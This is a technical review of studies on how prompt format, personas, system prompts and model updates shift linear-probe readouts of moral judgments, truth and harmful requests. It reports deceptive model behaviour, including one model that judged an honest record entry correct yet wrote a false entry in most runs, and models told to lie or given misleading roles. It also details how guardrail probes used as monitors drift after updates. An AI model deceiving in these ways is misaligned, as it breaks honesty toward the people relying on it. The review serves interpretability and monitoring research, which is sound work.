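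For each version, researchers can check for an offset and a change of direction as with any other format, using version A as the reference. The scenarios should include some acts for which the verdict does not match the expected first word of the reply. Otherwise, a probe at the final token might pass all these tests while measuring the reply rather than the verdict.

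## System prompts, personas and earlier conversation

A system prompt or an earlier exchange can change the activation at every word of the scenario that follows it. Some of this text, such as "You are a helpful assistant.", is only formatting and gives no reason for the score for theft to change. Other text specifies what the model should value, which persona it should play or what someone did earlier, so a different score may be reasonable.

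The most closely related experiments measure altruism in a model's own answers, empathy towards people in distress, and how a person's past conduct affects the activations. None of them measures how acceptable a described act is, so they provide only indirect evidence about moral scores read from activations.

### Instructions to be generous

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B play six economic games. In one of these, the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. The model played every game without a prefix, with each of five prefixes that encourage altruism, and with each of five that encourage self-interest.

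To build an altruism vector, they put the same ten prefixes before 50 dilemmas about, for example, charity and helping coworkers. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 100. They kept the pairs in which the answer with the altruistic prefix was rated at least 50 and the answer with the self-interested prefix was rated lower, then took the difference between the mean activations. The score is the projection onto this vector at layer 20 of 28, averaged over the answer's tokens. It can therefore rise just because the model writes "I will give half" instead of "I will keep it all".

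Within each game, altruistic prefixes produced higher projections than self-interested ones. Projections were also larger in games where the altruistic prefixes led to more generous answers. Sun and Zhang plot the averages without giving their values or splitting the variance, so it is unclear whether the prefix or the game affects the projections more.

Part of the prefix effect also follows from the way they built the vector. Suppose the altruistic prefixes add a₊ to the activations of every answer and the self-interested ones add a₋. If nothing else differs, the altruism vector is x = a₊ − a₋, and switching prefixes within a game changes the score by

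x·(a₊ − a₋) = ‖x‖²

This is positive whatever the prefixes add, even if they add only a trace of their wording. Testing with ten new prefixes would have avoided the problem.

Answers without a prefix had ratings and projections much like those with self-interested prefixes, rather than falling midway between the self-interested and altruistic ones. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism. Both explanations have some support. The model gave away only $15 on average in the Dictator Game, which left little room for more selfishness. Adding the altruism vector raised this to as much as $55, but subtracting large multiples of it also raised offers in two games, which wouldn't happen if selfishness and altruism were opposite ends of a single axis. However, answers became less coherent at such strengths.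 Under either explanation, the midpoint between two opposite system prompts is a poor estimate of a model's normal score.

The experiment uses the same vector in every condition, so it can show an offset but not a change of direction. To test for a change of direction, Sun and Zhang would have to fit a separate vector under each prefix, using answers that differ in generosity. The prefixes also explicitly tell the model to answer differently, so a higher score after an altruistic prefix isn't evidence of a faulty readout.

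### When behaviour changes more than the score

In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three instruction-tuned models to reply to people seeking emotional support. They put a short persona such as "You are a cynical person" before each post and compared the replies with those for "You are a person." A classifier rated how warmly each reply acknowledged the writer's feelings, on a scale from 0 to 2. The cynical persona lowered the average rating by 0.55 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.39 in Mistral-7B and 0.74 in Qwen2.5-7B.

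They also computed an empathy direction at layer 15 by taking the mean activation of 100 replies that acknowledged feelings and subtracting the mean activation of 100 replies that didn't. The score is the cosine between this direction and the average activation of the model's reply. No persona changed the score by more than 0.055.

The shift of 0.055 could be large, even though it is much smaller than 0.74, because the two numbers are on different scales. If v is short compared with the activation a, adding αv to a raises the cosine by roughly α‖v‖/‖a‖. When v is 5% as long as a, adding the whole vector raises the cosine by only about 0.05.

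Ha and colleagues had a better basis for comparison because they also steered the models, adding v to the activations or subtracting it while the model wrote its replies. In Llama and Mistral, steering moved the ratings and the cosines together, whereas personas often changed the ratings but moved the cosine much less. Different units therefore do not fully explain the mismatch. In Qwen, where the drop of 0.74 was found, the cosine responded only weakly even to steering, so a small shift in it means little.

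A model's behaviour can change while its score stays the same. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, where the score is the first and the warmth of the reply is their sum. Subtracting 3 from the first coordinate lowers both the score and the warmth by 3. A persona that subtracts 3 from the second also lowers the warmth by 3 but leaves the score unchanged. Steering shows that changing activations along v can change the model's empathy, but a persona may change it by shifting activations in other directions.

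The personas' average shifts lie mostly outside the subspace spanned by the directions for three components of empathy. That subspace captured 2.6% to 3.1% of the shifts' squared length, which puts the shifts at about 80 degrees to it. Ha and colleagues give a rough estimate that a random three-dimensional subspace would be expected to capture less than 0.1%. A small share can still be a sizeable movement, because if a shift were six times as long as v, a component with 3% of its squared length would be about as long as v.

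Ha and colleagues also changed formats within the experiment. They computed the direction v from the last token of raw text but scored the personas on averages over whole replies written in a chat template. They steered on raw text too, so the steering results can't show whether the template rotated v. Comparing each persona with "a person" in the same template removes a constant offset but not a rotation, and they didn't refit v under each persona.

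Another result suggests that a fixed correction wouldn't work. In Llama, adding v raised the rating by 0.17 for "a white person" but only 0.05 for "a black person", so the gap between them widened. This was a single run with 200 posts per persona, so the exact figures could change.

Some personas give the model more reason than others to respond differently. A cynic should presumably be less warm, but the "engineer" persona also lowered the rating in all three models, and it is harder to see why an engineer should care less.

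### A record of earlier good deeds

In *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), the model plays a named person, reads about one thing that person did last week, and then makes an unrelated decision. For example, a utility company has credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and Alex can return all of it, half or nothing. The researchers put a good, neutral or bad deed before the same decision and rotated the answer letters among the three options.

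They computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation after neutral deeds from the mean after good ones. At each layer, they tried the last token of the record and the last token of the prompt. The record's last token comes before the decision about the €30, while the activation at the prompt's last token can reflect the deed, the decision and the coming answer.

To choose a layer and token for each model, they added and subtracted every candidate direction on 60 held-out pairings of records and decisions. A candidate had to meet these conditions:

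- Adding it made the most moral option more likely and subtracting it made that option less likely, at two strengths, with no loss of effect at the higher one.
- At least two thirds of the items moved the right way.
- The permitted answer letters kept at least 95% of their probability, and the activations stayed close to their normal length.
- It shifted all three options in a consistent order and had more effect than a direction built from good but morally irrelevant events.

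From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that did best on its weakest criterion. These rules select for control over the answer rather than for a good readout. In seven of the eight models, another layer separated good from neutral records better on the test set.

The table gives the test results. The fourth column is the share of matched pairs in which the good record scored higher, and the fifth is calculated from the AUROC.

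| Model | Token | AUROC, good against neutral record | Matched pairs in the right order | Shift in standard deviations | Rise in probability of the most moral option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | End of record | 0.94 | 93% | 2.2 | 9.7 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | End of record | 0.83 | 83% | 1.3 | 3.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | End of prompt | 0.74 | 78% | 0.9 | 4.1 points |
| Ministral 8B | End of prompt | 0.73 | 87% | 0.9 | 1.8 points |
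| Llama 3.2 3B | End of prompt | 0.68 | 80% | 0.7 | 3.3 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | End of prompt | 0.68 | 75% | 0.7 | 0.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | End of prompt | 0.64 | 72% | 0.5 | 3.8 points |
| OLMo 2 1B | End of prompt | 0.59 | 71% | 0.3 | 0.3 points |

If the scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ after both kinds of record, and the good record raises the mean by δ, then

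AUROC = Φ(δ/(σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.684 gives δ = 0.68σ. In six of the eight models, the record therefore shifts the score by less than the ordinary spread between items.

Matching helps only for scores read at the end of the prompt, by which point both prompts in a pair contain the same decision. At the end of the record, the two prompts contain unrelated deeds and little else, and matching makes no difference. On the same assumptions, the content that matched prompts share, mainly the decision, accounts for between a third and 85% of the variance in the six models read at the end of the prompt.

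OLMo 2 7B shows the reverse of the empathy result. Its score orders three quarters of the pairs correctly, but its 0.9-point rise in moral choices is within the margin of error, as are the rises in Qwen and OLMo 2 1B.

Comparing good deeds with good but morally irrelevant events tests whether the effect is specific to morality. When the events appeared as text, good deeds had a clearly larger effect on the choice in only two of the eight models. When La Cava and Tagarelli added the corresponding directions to the activations, the moral direction had the larger effect on probability in 14 of 16 combinations of model and sign. But that test favours the moral direction, because they had chosen the layer and token partly for that direction's advantage over the non-moral one. Choosing the best layer and token for each direction separately would be fairer.

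The design can't show whether a record shifts moral scores or changes the direction that separates good choices from bad ones. The direction used here separates two kinds of record, so a higher score means a better record, and no one fitted a direction between good and bad choices under each record. The same vector can have a different effect in another prompt layout. On prompts from a different dataset, which state a norm and give two options, adding the vector to OLMo 2 1B made the moral choice less likely.

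La Cava and Tagarelli treat the record as irrelevant to the decision, and Alex's past doesn't change who owns the €30. But the prompt says "You are Alex" and asks which action "you" will take, so a model that plays Alex consistently has some reason to use the record. It has no such reason when the record describes somebody else's deed. Changing the name weakened the effect in four models, but in three a stranger's good deed still raised the odds of the moral choice.

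Asking for a judgment would be a stricter test than asking for an action, because a model's judgments and actions can differ. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson wrote each scenario in the second person to test a model's actions and in the third person to test its judgments. In one case, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's judgments consistently favoured an honest entry in a record, but the model made a false entry in 20 of 32 runs.

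Longer conversations can change how statements score relative to each other, as well as the average score. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracks linear directions for features such as factuality and ethics. A model may represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or vice versa, while its representation of generic information mostly stays the same. A constant offset would move both kinds of information equally, so the conversation's effect depends on the content. The paper suggests that the conversation may cue the model to play a role, which would make some of these changes appropriate.

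### How the assistant's voice could shift a moral score

A role could also produce an offset if the direction for a way of speaking overlaps with the moral direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, computed an assistant-voice direction in OLMo-3 7B by comparing texts in an assistant's voice with matched texts in a neutral voice. Its average absolute cosine with the directions for individual moral foundations was 0.076 in the base model and 0.085 in the tuned one, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. Yet its projection onto a three-dimensional moral subspace had a length of 0.51 in both models, on a scale where 1 means the direction lies entirely within the subspace.

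Small cosines and a large projection are compatible. Take two directions 10 degrees apart and a third in the same plane, perpendicular to the line midway between them. Its cosines with the two are 0.087 and −0.087, although it lies wholly within the plane they span. In general,

squared projection = cᵀG⁻¹c

where c lists the new direction's cosines with the moral directions and G contains the moral directions' cosines with each other.

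This geometry probably isn't the main explanation. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports an average cosine of 0.26 between pairs of foundation directions in a smaller OLMo model. If every pair had that cosine here, and the voice direction had an absolute cosine of 0.085 with each of the six foundation directions, its projection onto their span could be at most √(6 × 0.085²/0.74), or about 0.24.

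The figure of 0.51 comes from a three-dimensional subspace that Reblitz-Richardson built from Moral Stories, ETHICS and a set of fables, rather than from the foundation directions. If the three directions were perpendicular, a cosine of about 0.29 with each would be enough to produce 0.51. In the tuned model, each source's direction projected between 0.52 and 0.64 onto the span of the other two. The assistant's voice is therefore almost as close to this subspace as moral text from one source is to the span of the other two.

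Suppose a persona moves activations by 10 units along the voice direction, and scores for good and bad conduct differ by 4 points on a moral direction of length 1. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.085, the persona shifts the score by 0.85 points. A moral direction inside the subspace could have a cosine of up to 0.51 with the voice direction, so its score could shift by up to 5.1 points, more than the difference between good and bad conduct.

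These offsets are possible but haven't been observed. Reblitz-Richardson compared voices without scoring the same scenario under several personas, so the measurement can't separate an offset from a changed direction. The three sources also contrast moral with neutral text, so a shift along their directions might make a passage look more concerned with morality without making the conduct look better. A change of voice alone is no reason for a different verdict, and removing the voice's direction left Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on moral judgments at 75%. A probe's score could therefore shift with the voice while the model's answers stay the same.

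Averaging over personas may not remove such offsets, if they exist. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that the default assistant lies near one end of the main axis along which models' activations vary between roles. Most other roles would therefore shift the activations in the same direction along that axis, so their average would be shifted too.

The last tokens of a chat template are a poor place to look for this overlap. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) estimated that activations just before the assistant's reply in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, compared with 40 or more at the words of the text. In a space of 15 dimensions, a random direction typically has a projection of about √(3/15) = 0.45 onto a three-dimensional subspace. Known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47 just before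 the reply, below the 0.557 exceeded by the top 5% of random directions drawn to match the spread of the activations. A low projection there is therefore not evidence that a persona doesn't overlap with the moral subspace.

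## Truth and harm probes: lost thresholds and changed directions

The moral studies rarely show whether a new format only makes the old threshold between acceptable and unacceptable conduct inaccurate or also changes the probe's direction. Probes for truth and harmful requests are better suited to this question because their labels are more settled. Harm labels are less settled than truth labels, since they often record what a moderation system flagged or what a well-behaved model should refuse, but few people would dispute that helping someone kill a person is worse than helping someone end a computer program.

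Some of these experiments change the prompt, but others change the model or the wording of the statement. Activations can differ between models given the same prompt, so the experiments that change the model don't measure the effect of prompt format.

### One probe, four writing styles

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tests whether a truth probe still works when the writing style changes. The researchers took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair as textbook prose, a patient's plain question, a doctor's terse note and casual internet talk. The doctor's note shortens a full sentence about the most common cause of right-sided heart failure to "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" The chat template and the yes/no question after the answer stayed the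 same, so the experiment varies the wording but not the format.

The probes were trained on textbook versions of 400 questions and tested on the other 100. Averaged over four models, the AUROC was 0.775 for textbook prose, 0.728 for patients' questions, 0.696 for casual talk and 0.631 for doctors' notes. The ranking weakened outside textbook prose but stayed better than chance in every style.

The threshold was much less stable. These probes convert a raw score into a probability, and researchers normally use 0.5 as the cut-off. In one model, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A probability of 0.04 corresponds to a raw score of about −3.2, and one that rounds to 1.00 corresponds to at least 5.3, so the best cut-offs differed by at least about 8.5 points in raw score.

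That range probably overstates the offset. Each style had only 200 test items, and when scores for right and wrong answers overlap as much as they do in the doctors' notes, many cut-offs work almost equally well, so which one comes out best depends partly on chance. The probes were also badly overconfident. Their probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.34 on average, and rescaling the scores with some labelled examples reduced this gap to 0.135.

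On a second medical exam, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.561. In a small test of whether question format caused the drop, the researchers rewrote 100 of the exam's short questions as longer patient stories, like those in the probe's training data, and left the answers unchanged. The AUROC was 0.559, so the unfamiliar format doesn't seem to have been the cause. By elimination, the researchers suspect that the way the exam's wrong answers were written is responsible.

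The method of finding the direction also mattered. On the doctors' notes, a plain difference of class means had an AUROC 0.070 higher than logistic regression. The researchers think logistic regression had overfit the textbook examples.

### New models, same prompts

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, changed the model and kept the prompts the same. Tsatsos trained a harm probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model. These were the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. All the models received text without a chat template, so each base model and its successors processed the same tokens.

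The 450 training prompts come from XSTest, a test set that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. In the successors, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Probe directions can turn by these angles with only small losses in AUROC because AUROC falls slowly when two groups are well separated. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.923. If the scores are normally distributed, the two groups' means are 2.02 standard deviations apart. If the activations also vary equally in all directions, the measured turn of 31 degrees would reduce that distance to 1.72 and the AUROC to 0.889. The old probe's measured AUROC was 0.903.

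The old probes also did better than their angles predicted on the other three distilled models. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn lay in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, where movement can't affect the score. Distillation also turned directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", by similar amounts, so the turn wasn't specific to harm.

The thresholds transferred less well to the distilled models. At the default cut-off, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. On the distilled models, the same probes and cut-off flagged 38% to 68%.

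The probes' performance fell more when the dataset changed than when the model changed. A cut-off that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, which scored lower overall. A new cut-off could fix only part of this, because the probes' AUROC was also lower on OR-Bench (0.67 to 0.84, versus 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest).

### False alarms after a model update

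Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied what happens when a company keeps a harm probe's threshold after replacing the model. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to a later version of the model. Across 18 comparisons covering 16 updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one, while the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

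The table gives six of the comparisons. The first two use a different set of prompts from the rest.

| Update | Input format | False-positive rate, new divided by old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | Raw text for both | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to final tuned version | Raw text for both | 3.1 | 38% → 57% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
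| OLMo-2-7B, base to first tuned version | Raw text, then chat template | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | New version adds a default system text | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | New default system text | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | Unchanged chat format | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

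In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is larger than these two rates give because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from many random splits of the prompts. If the harmless prompts' scores were normally distributed, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce this rise. Such a shift would also make the probe catch more harmful prompts, and it did catch more. In the last row, the scores moved down, and the probe missed many more harmful prompts.

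However, a shift alone explained few of the changes. Shire and Kim shifted the old scores to the new mean and checked whether this reproduced the new false-positive rate. Across all layers in the first half of the study, the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 120 cases. Matching the new mean reproduced the new rate to within that factor in only 32 of those cases, while matching both the mean and the standard deviation did so in 103. Most updates therefore rescaled the scores as well as shifting them.

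Scale strongly affects the false-positive rate here because a threshold set for a 1% rate lies far out in the tail. If scores are normally distributed, a 20% wider spread raises the rate from 1% to 2.6% even when the mean doesn't change. A moral threshold usually lies between two groups of scenarios, where a change in spread has less effect but an offset can still move many scenarios across the threshold.

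Only three of the 18 comparisons involve a change of input format, and the model's weights also change in all three. For OLMo-2, the ratio was larger when the format switched from raw text to a chat template (5.9) than when both versions received raw text (3.1). This difference can't be attributed to the template alone, because the two comparisons also use different tuned versions and different prompts. Running every version of the model in both formats would measure the template's effect.

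In the templated prompts, Shire and Kim averaged the activations over the user's message only, so the template's closing tokens couldn't affect the scores, but a default system text before the message could. An update that changed both Qwen's weights and its system text left the false-positive rate almost unchanged. But the same probe and threshold flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.4 times as often after the update, so a threshold that still works on one kind of harmless text can fail on another.

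The threshold is easy to fix if the reference prompts are reliable. Resetting it with 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons in the first half of the study. The prompts didn't need new labels because changing the model doesn't affect whether a prompt is harmless.

### The same statement before "Answer:"

Poulis and colleagues fitted a separate truth probe for each prompt format. In the simplest format, the model receives only a statement, such as the claim that Paris is in France. The main alternative puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. The statements include single facts about cities, negations, pairs of facts, counting tasks and sums. Most of the published results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

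The two formats produced quite different directions, with low cosine similarity in the early and middle layers. The directions were almost perpendicular for the simpler city statements. For sums and counting tasks, they became more similar in the last layers.

Sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also trained probes on prompts with three other instructions, one asking whether the statement was true or false and two asking whether the model could evaluate the statement or sum. The directions from all the instructed prompts agreed closely with one another. Their training sets were the same size as those for the bare-statement probes, so noisy estimates should have lowered the cosines between the instructed directions too.

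Using a bare-statement probe on the questioned statements lowered the AUROC moderately for sums and by a large amount in all layers for the counting tasks. For single city facts and their negations, the AUROC dropped sharply, but only in certain layers. An offset can't cause any of these drops, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the statements in the same order. In many layers the bare-statement probe still worked on the simple facts, which shows that two nearly perpendicular directions can both separate true from false statements.

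It would be natural to conclude that asking about truth changes the truth direction. The control prompts point to a more specific cause:

| Before the statement | After the statement | Agreement with the bare-statement direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Low |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer" and a full stop | Low, and almost the same in every layer |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | High |
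| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with a truth question |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with a truth question |

Replacing the colon with a full stop hardly changed the direction, so the colon isn't responsible. Dropping the word "Answer" brought the direction back close to the one for bare statements, even with the question still there. Meaningless words in front of the statement were enough to turn the direction when "Answer:" followed. The question turned it further than the meaningless words did, so it does contribute, but apparently only in combination with the ending.

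The reading position may explain this. Without "Answer", the researchers read the activation at the full stop that ends the statement, as they do for a bare statement. With it, they read the activation slightly later, where the model is about to reply. Zhao and colleagues found a similar change over a few tokens, from harmfulness at the end of a request to refusal at the end of the prompt. The reading position would also help explain why the four instructions agree closely, since all four end in "Answer:".

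Probes can transfer better at the later position. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to the simpler city statements in the bare format, but under the instructions its average AUROC on them was 0.96. The tasks may have the upcoming reply in common at that position. The probe can't simply be detecting the word "yes", since one instruction asks for "true" or "false" and the direction found under it still agrees with the others, but it could be detecting any affirmative reply. Reversing the question to "Is the following false?" would test this.

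### Told to lie

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) tracked a truth direction across the layers of a model instructed to give false answers. The user always asked whether a statement was true or false. The system prompt was either an ordinary one, such as "You are a helpful assistant" (the honest condition), or one of 156 differently worded instructions to lie. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones, separately for each condition.

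In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were roughly parallel once true and false statements had separated. The directions began to diverge at about layer 9 of 32, became perpendicular, and were nearly opposite in the late layers. The largest drop in their cosine from the first half of the layers to the second averaged 1.45, where a drop of 2 would be a complete reversal.

The result for lying is well supported. When the researchers shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times, drops this large were very rare (p < 0.0001). The size of a drop means little without that test, because the measure picks the largest drop among many pairs of layers and so will be fairly high even when nothing systematic is happening. In a related condition, where the system prompt told the model to agree with a user who held a wrong opinion, the average drop was 1.16, no larger than shuffled labels tended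 to produce (p = 0.632). The condition chosen as a negative control, in which the model made honest mistakes, had a drop of only 0.88 but still passed the test.

The late layers seem to reflect the coming answer more than the facts. When the model is told to lie, it answers "False" to a true statement, and the statement's activation at that point resembles that of a false statement in the honest condition. For the six system prompts that failed to make the model lie, the average drop was smaller (1.03). Yang and colleagues also copied the outputs of a few attention heads from the lying runs into the honest ones, and the answer and the direction changed together. They conclude that the two changes have a common cause, but don't claim that the change in direction produces the lie.

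The direction also changed without an explicit order to lie, when the system prompt gave the model a role with a motive to mislead, such as a car salesman asked about a rigged emissions test.

### The layer can decide the conclusion

Suppose true and false statements are two standard deviations apart in every layer, with or without the instruction to lie in the system prompt, but the direction that separates them can differ between the two conditions. A probe trained on the honest runs has an AUROC of 0.92 on the lying runs in layers where the two directions are the same, 0.50 where they are perpendicular and 0.08 where they are opposite. A probe refitted on the lying runs has an AUROC of 0.92 in all of these layers. A researcher could therefore report that the system prompt has no effect on the truth signal, destroys it or reverses it, depending on the layer.

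Poulis and colleagues found a similar problem without any change of instruction. A probe trained on plain city statements between layers 4 and 10 almost always scored true negations, such as "Paris is not in Australia", below false ones. A probe trained the same way in the middle layers handled both plain and negated statements. The early probe had evidently learned something tied to the wording, even though its AUROC on new plain statements was nearly perfect.

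Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler earlier described truth as occupying two directions, one that works for all sentences and one that reverses under negation. Their account rests on layer 12 alone. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong at that layer, but the reversing one dominated in earlier layers and the general one in later layers.

The rule for choosing a layer can also make a probe look more stable than it is. In the medical study, the average drop from textbook prose to the other styles was 0.095 when the researchers picked the best layer separately for each style. When they picked one layer using only textbook prose, as they would have to without data from the other styles, the drop was 0.160. A comparison of moral formats that takes the best layer in each format favors the probe in the same way. Results for all layers, or for one layer fixed in advance, would be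 more informative.

### When the conversation moves on

In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned about 5,200 true and false statements into short conversations in which an assistant makes the statement. The conversation ends with the statement in three basic formats and continues with unrelated small talk in three longer ones.

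Centring the activations separately for each format and topic removes any constant offset, but it does not correct for the change from short to long conversations. With this centring, probes trained on bare statements or short conversations worked well on other short conversations but very poorly on longer ones, in both models tested.

The probe may have failed because the truth direction at the last token changed, or because the activation there carries little information about a statement made several sentences earlier. Plots of the Llama model's activations suggest at least a change of scale. Activations from the longer conversations were so tightly bunched when projected onto the two main directions of the short ones that the researchers had to enlarge the plot to show them.

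To fix this, they ended every conversation, short or long, with the same sentence asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. Probes trained on short conversations with this ending transferred to long ones much better in every format. Ending with an unrelated request to count letters also improved transfer, but by less. Part of the gain therefore comes from reading the score after the same words each time, and part from prompting the model to consider truthfulness. The shared ending slightly reduced accuracy between some of the short formats.

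Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained truth probes on plain statements in Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The probes separated right from wrong answers better than chance in both formats, and on the multiple-choice questions they tended to outperform probes trained on those questions. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped, and whether some of those examples were wrong made almost no difference.

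This is compatible with the other two studies because the answer being tested comes last in Bao and colleagues' prompts. Truth probes seem to transfer fairly well when the prompt ends with the claim being tested. They do worse when small talk or a cue such as "Answer:" comes between the claim and the token where researchers read the score.

Even in this favourable case, the default threshold worked poorly. On the short-answer questions, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

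Bao and colleagues also found that truth directions were more consistent in more capable models. Probes trained on affirmative statements beat chance on negated statements for all six topics in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but for none in Llama-2-7B. A probe can beat chance and still make many errors, but the trend suggests some of the instability measured in small models may not apply to large ones.

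### From settled facts to contested conduct

Lost thresholds are likely to be a problem for moral scores too, because the method is the same whatever the probe measures. Researchers who classify conduct as acceptable whenever the score is positive should therefore check the threshold in every format, even if the AUROC barely changes.

A moral threshold is harder to repair than a harm threshold. Shire and Kim could reuse their harmless prompts because those prompts stay harmless when the model changes. A moral study can't assume that its reference scenarios keep their moral labels when a system prompt sets a new standard, as in the strict magistrate example.

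The effect of the prompt's ending should carry over to moral scores, because it depends on what the model is about to do at the token where the score is read. To test this, researchers could copy the control from the truth study by putting a moral question before each scenario, running the prompt with and without a closing "Answer:", and fitting a direction in each version. If the directions differ as much as they did for truth, two moral studies may disagree only because their prompts ended differently.

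Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the conduct is acceptable might make scores from different formats more comparable. But the score would then describe the model's state after that question, so the method can't measure what a scenario evokes when nobody asks for a judgment. Earlier text would also still influence the score. In the lying experiment, every prompt contained the same question about truth, and the system prompt still reversed the late direction.

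The small AUROC losses in the harm study are less reassuring for moral scores, because truth and harm probes separate two groups, whereas researchers often want to compare moral scenarios that lie close together on a scale. If activations are normally distributed and vary equally along the old direction and the one it turns towards, a turn of θ degrees reverses the order of a random pair of scenarios with probability θ/180. A 30-degree turn would reverse one pair in six, although a murder would still almost always score below a rescue.

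A reversed direction is harder to interpret without an answer key. When a model is told to lie, the facts stay the same, so researchers know that a reversed direction in the late layers doesn't mean the false statements have become true. If a system prompt tells the model to judge acts as a ruthless warlord would and the moral direction reverses, the late layers may contain only the reply that suits the role, or the model may represent the acts differently. If earlier layers still ranked the acts in the same order, that would favour the role-playing explanation. But this evidence would be weak if those layers mostly reflect loaded words, and they may not yet contain a verdict that depends on combining several facts. In the truth study, the truth direction for harder sums emerged only late in the network.
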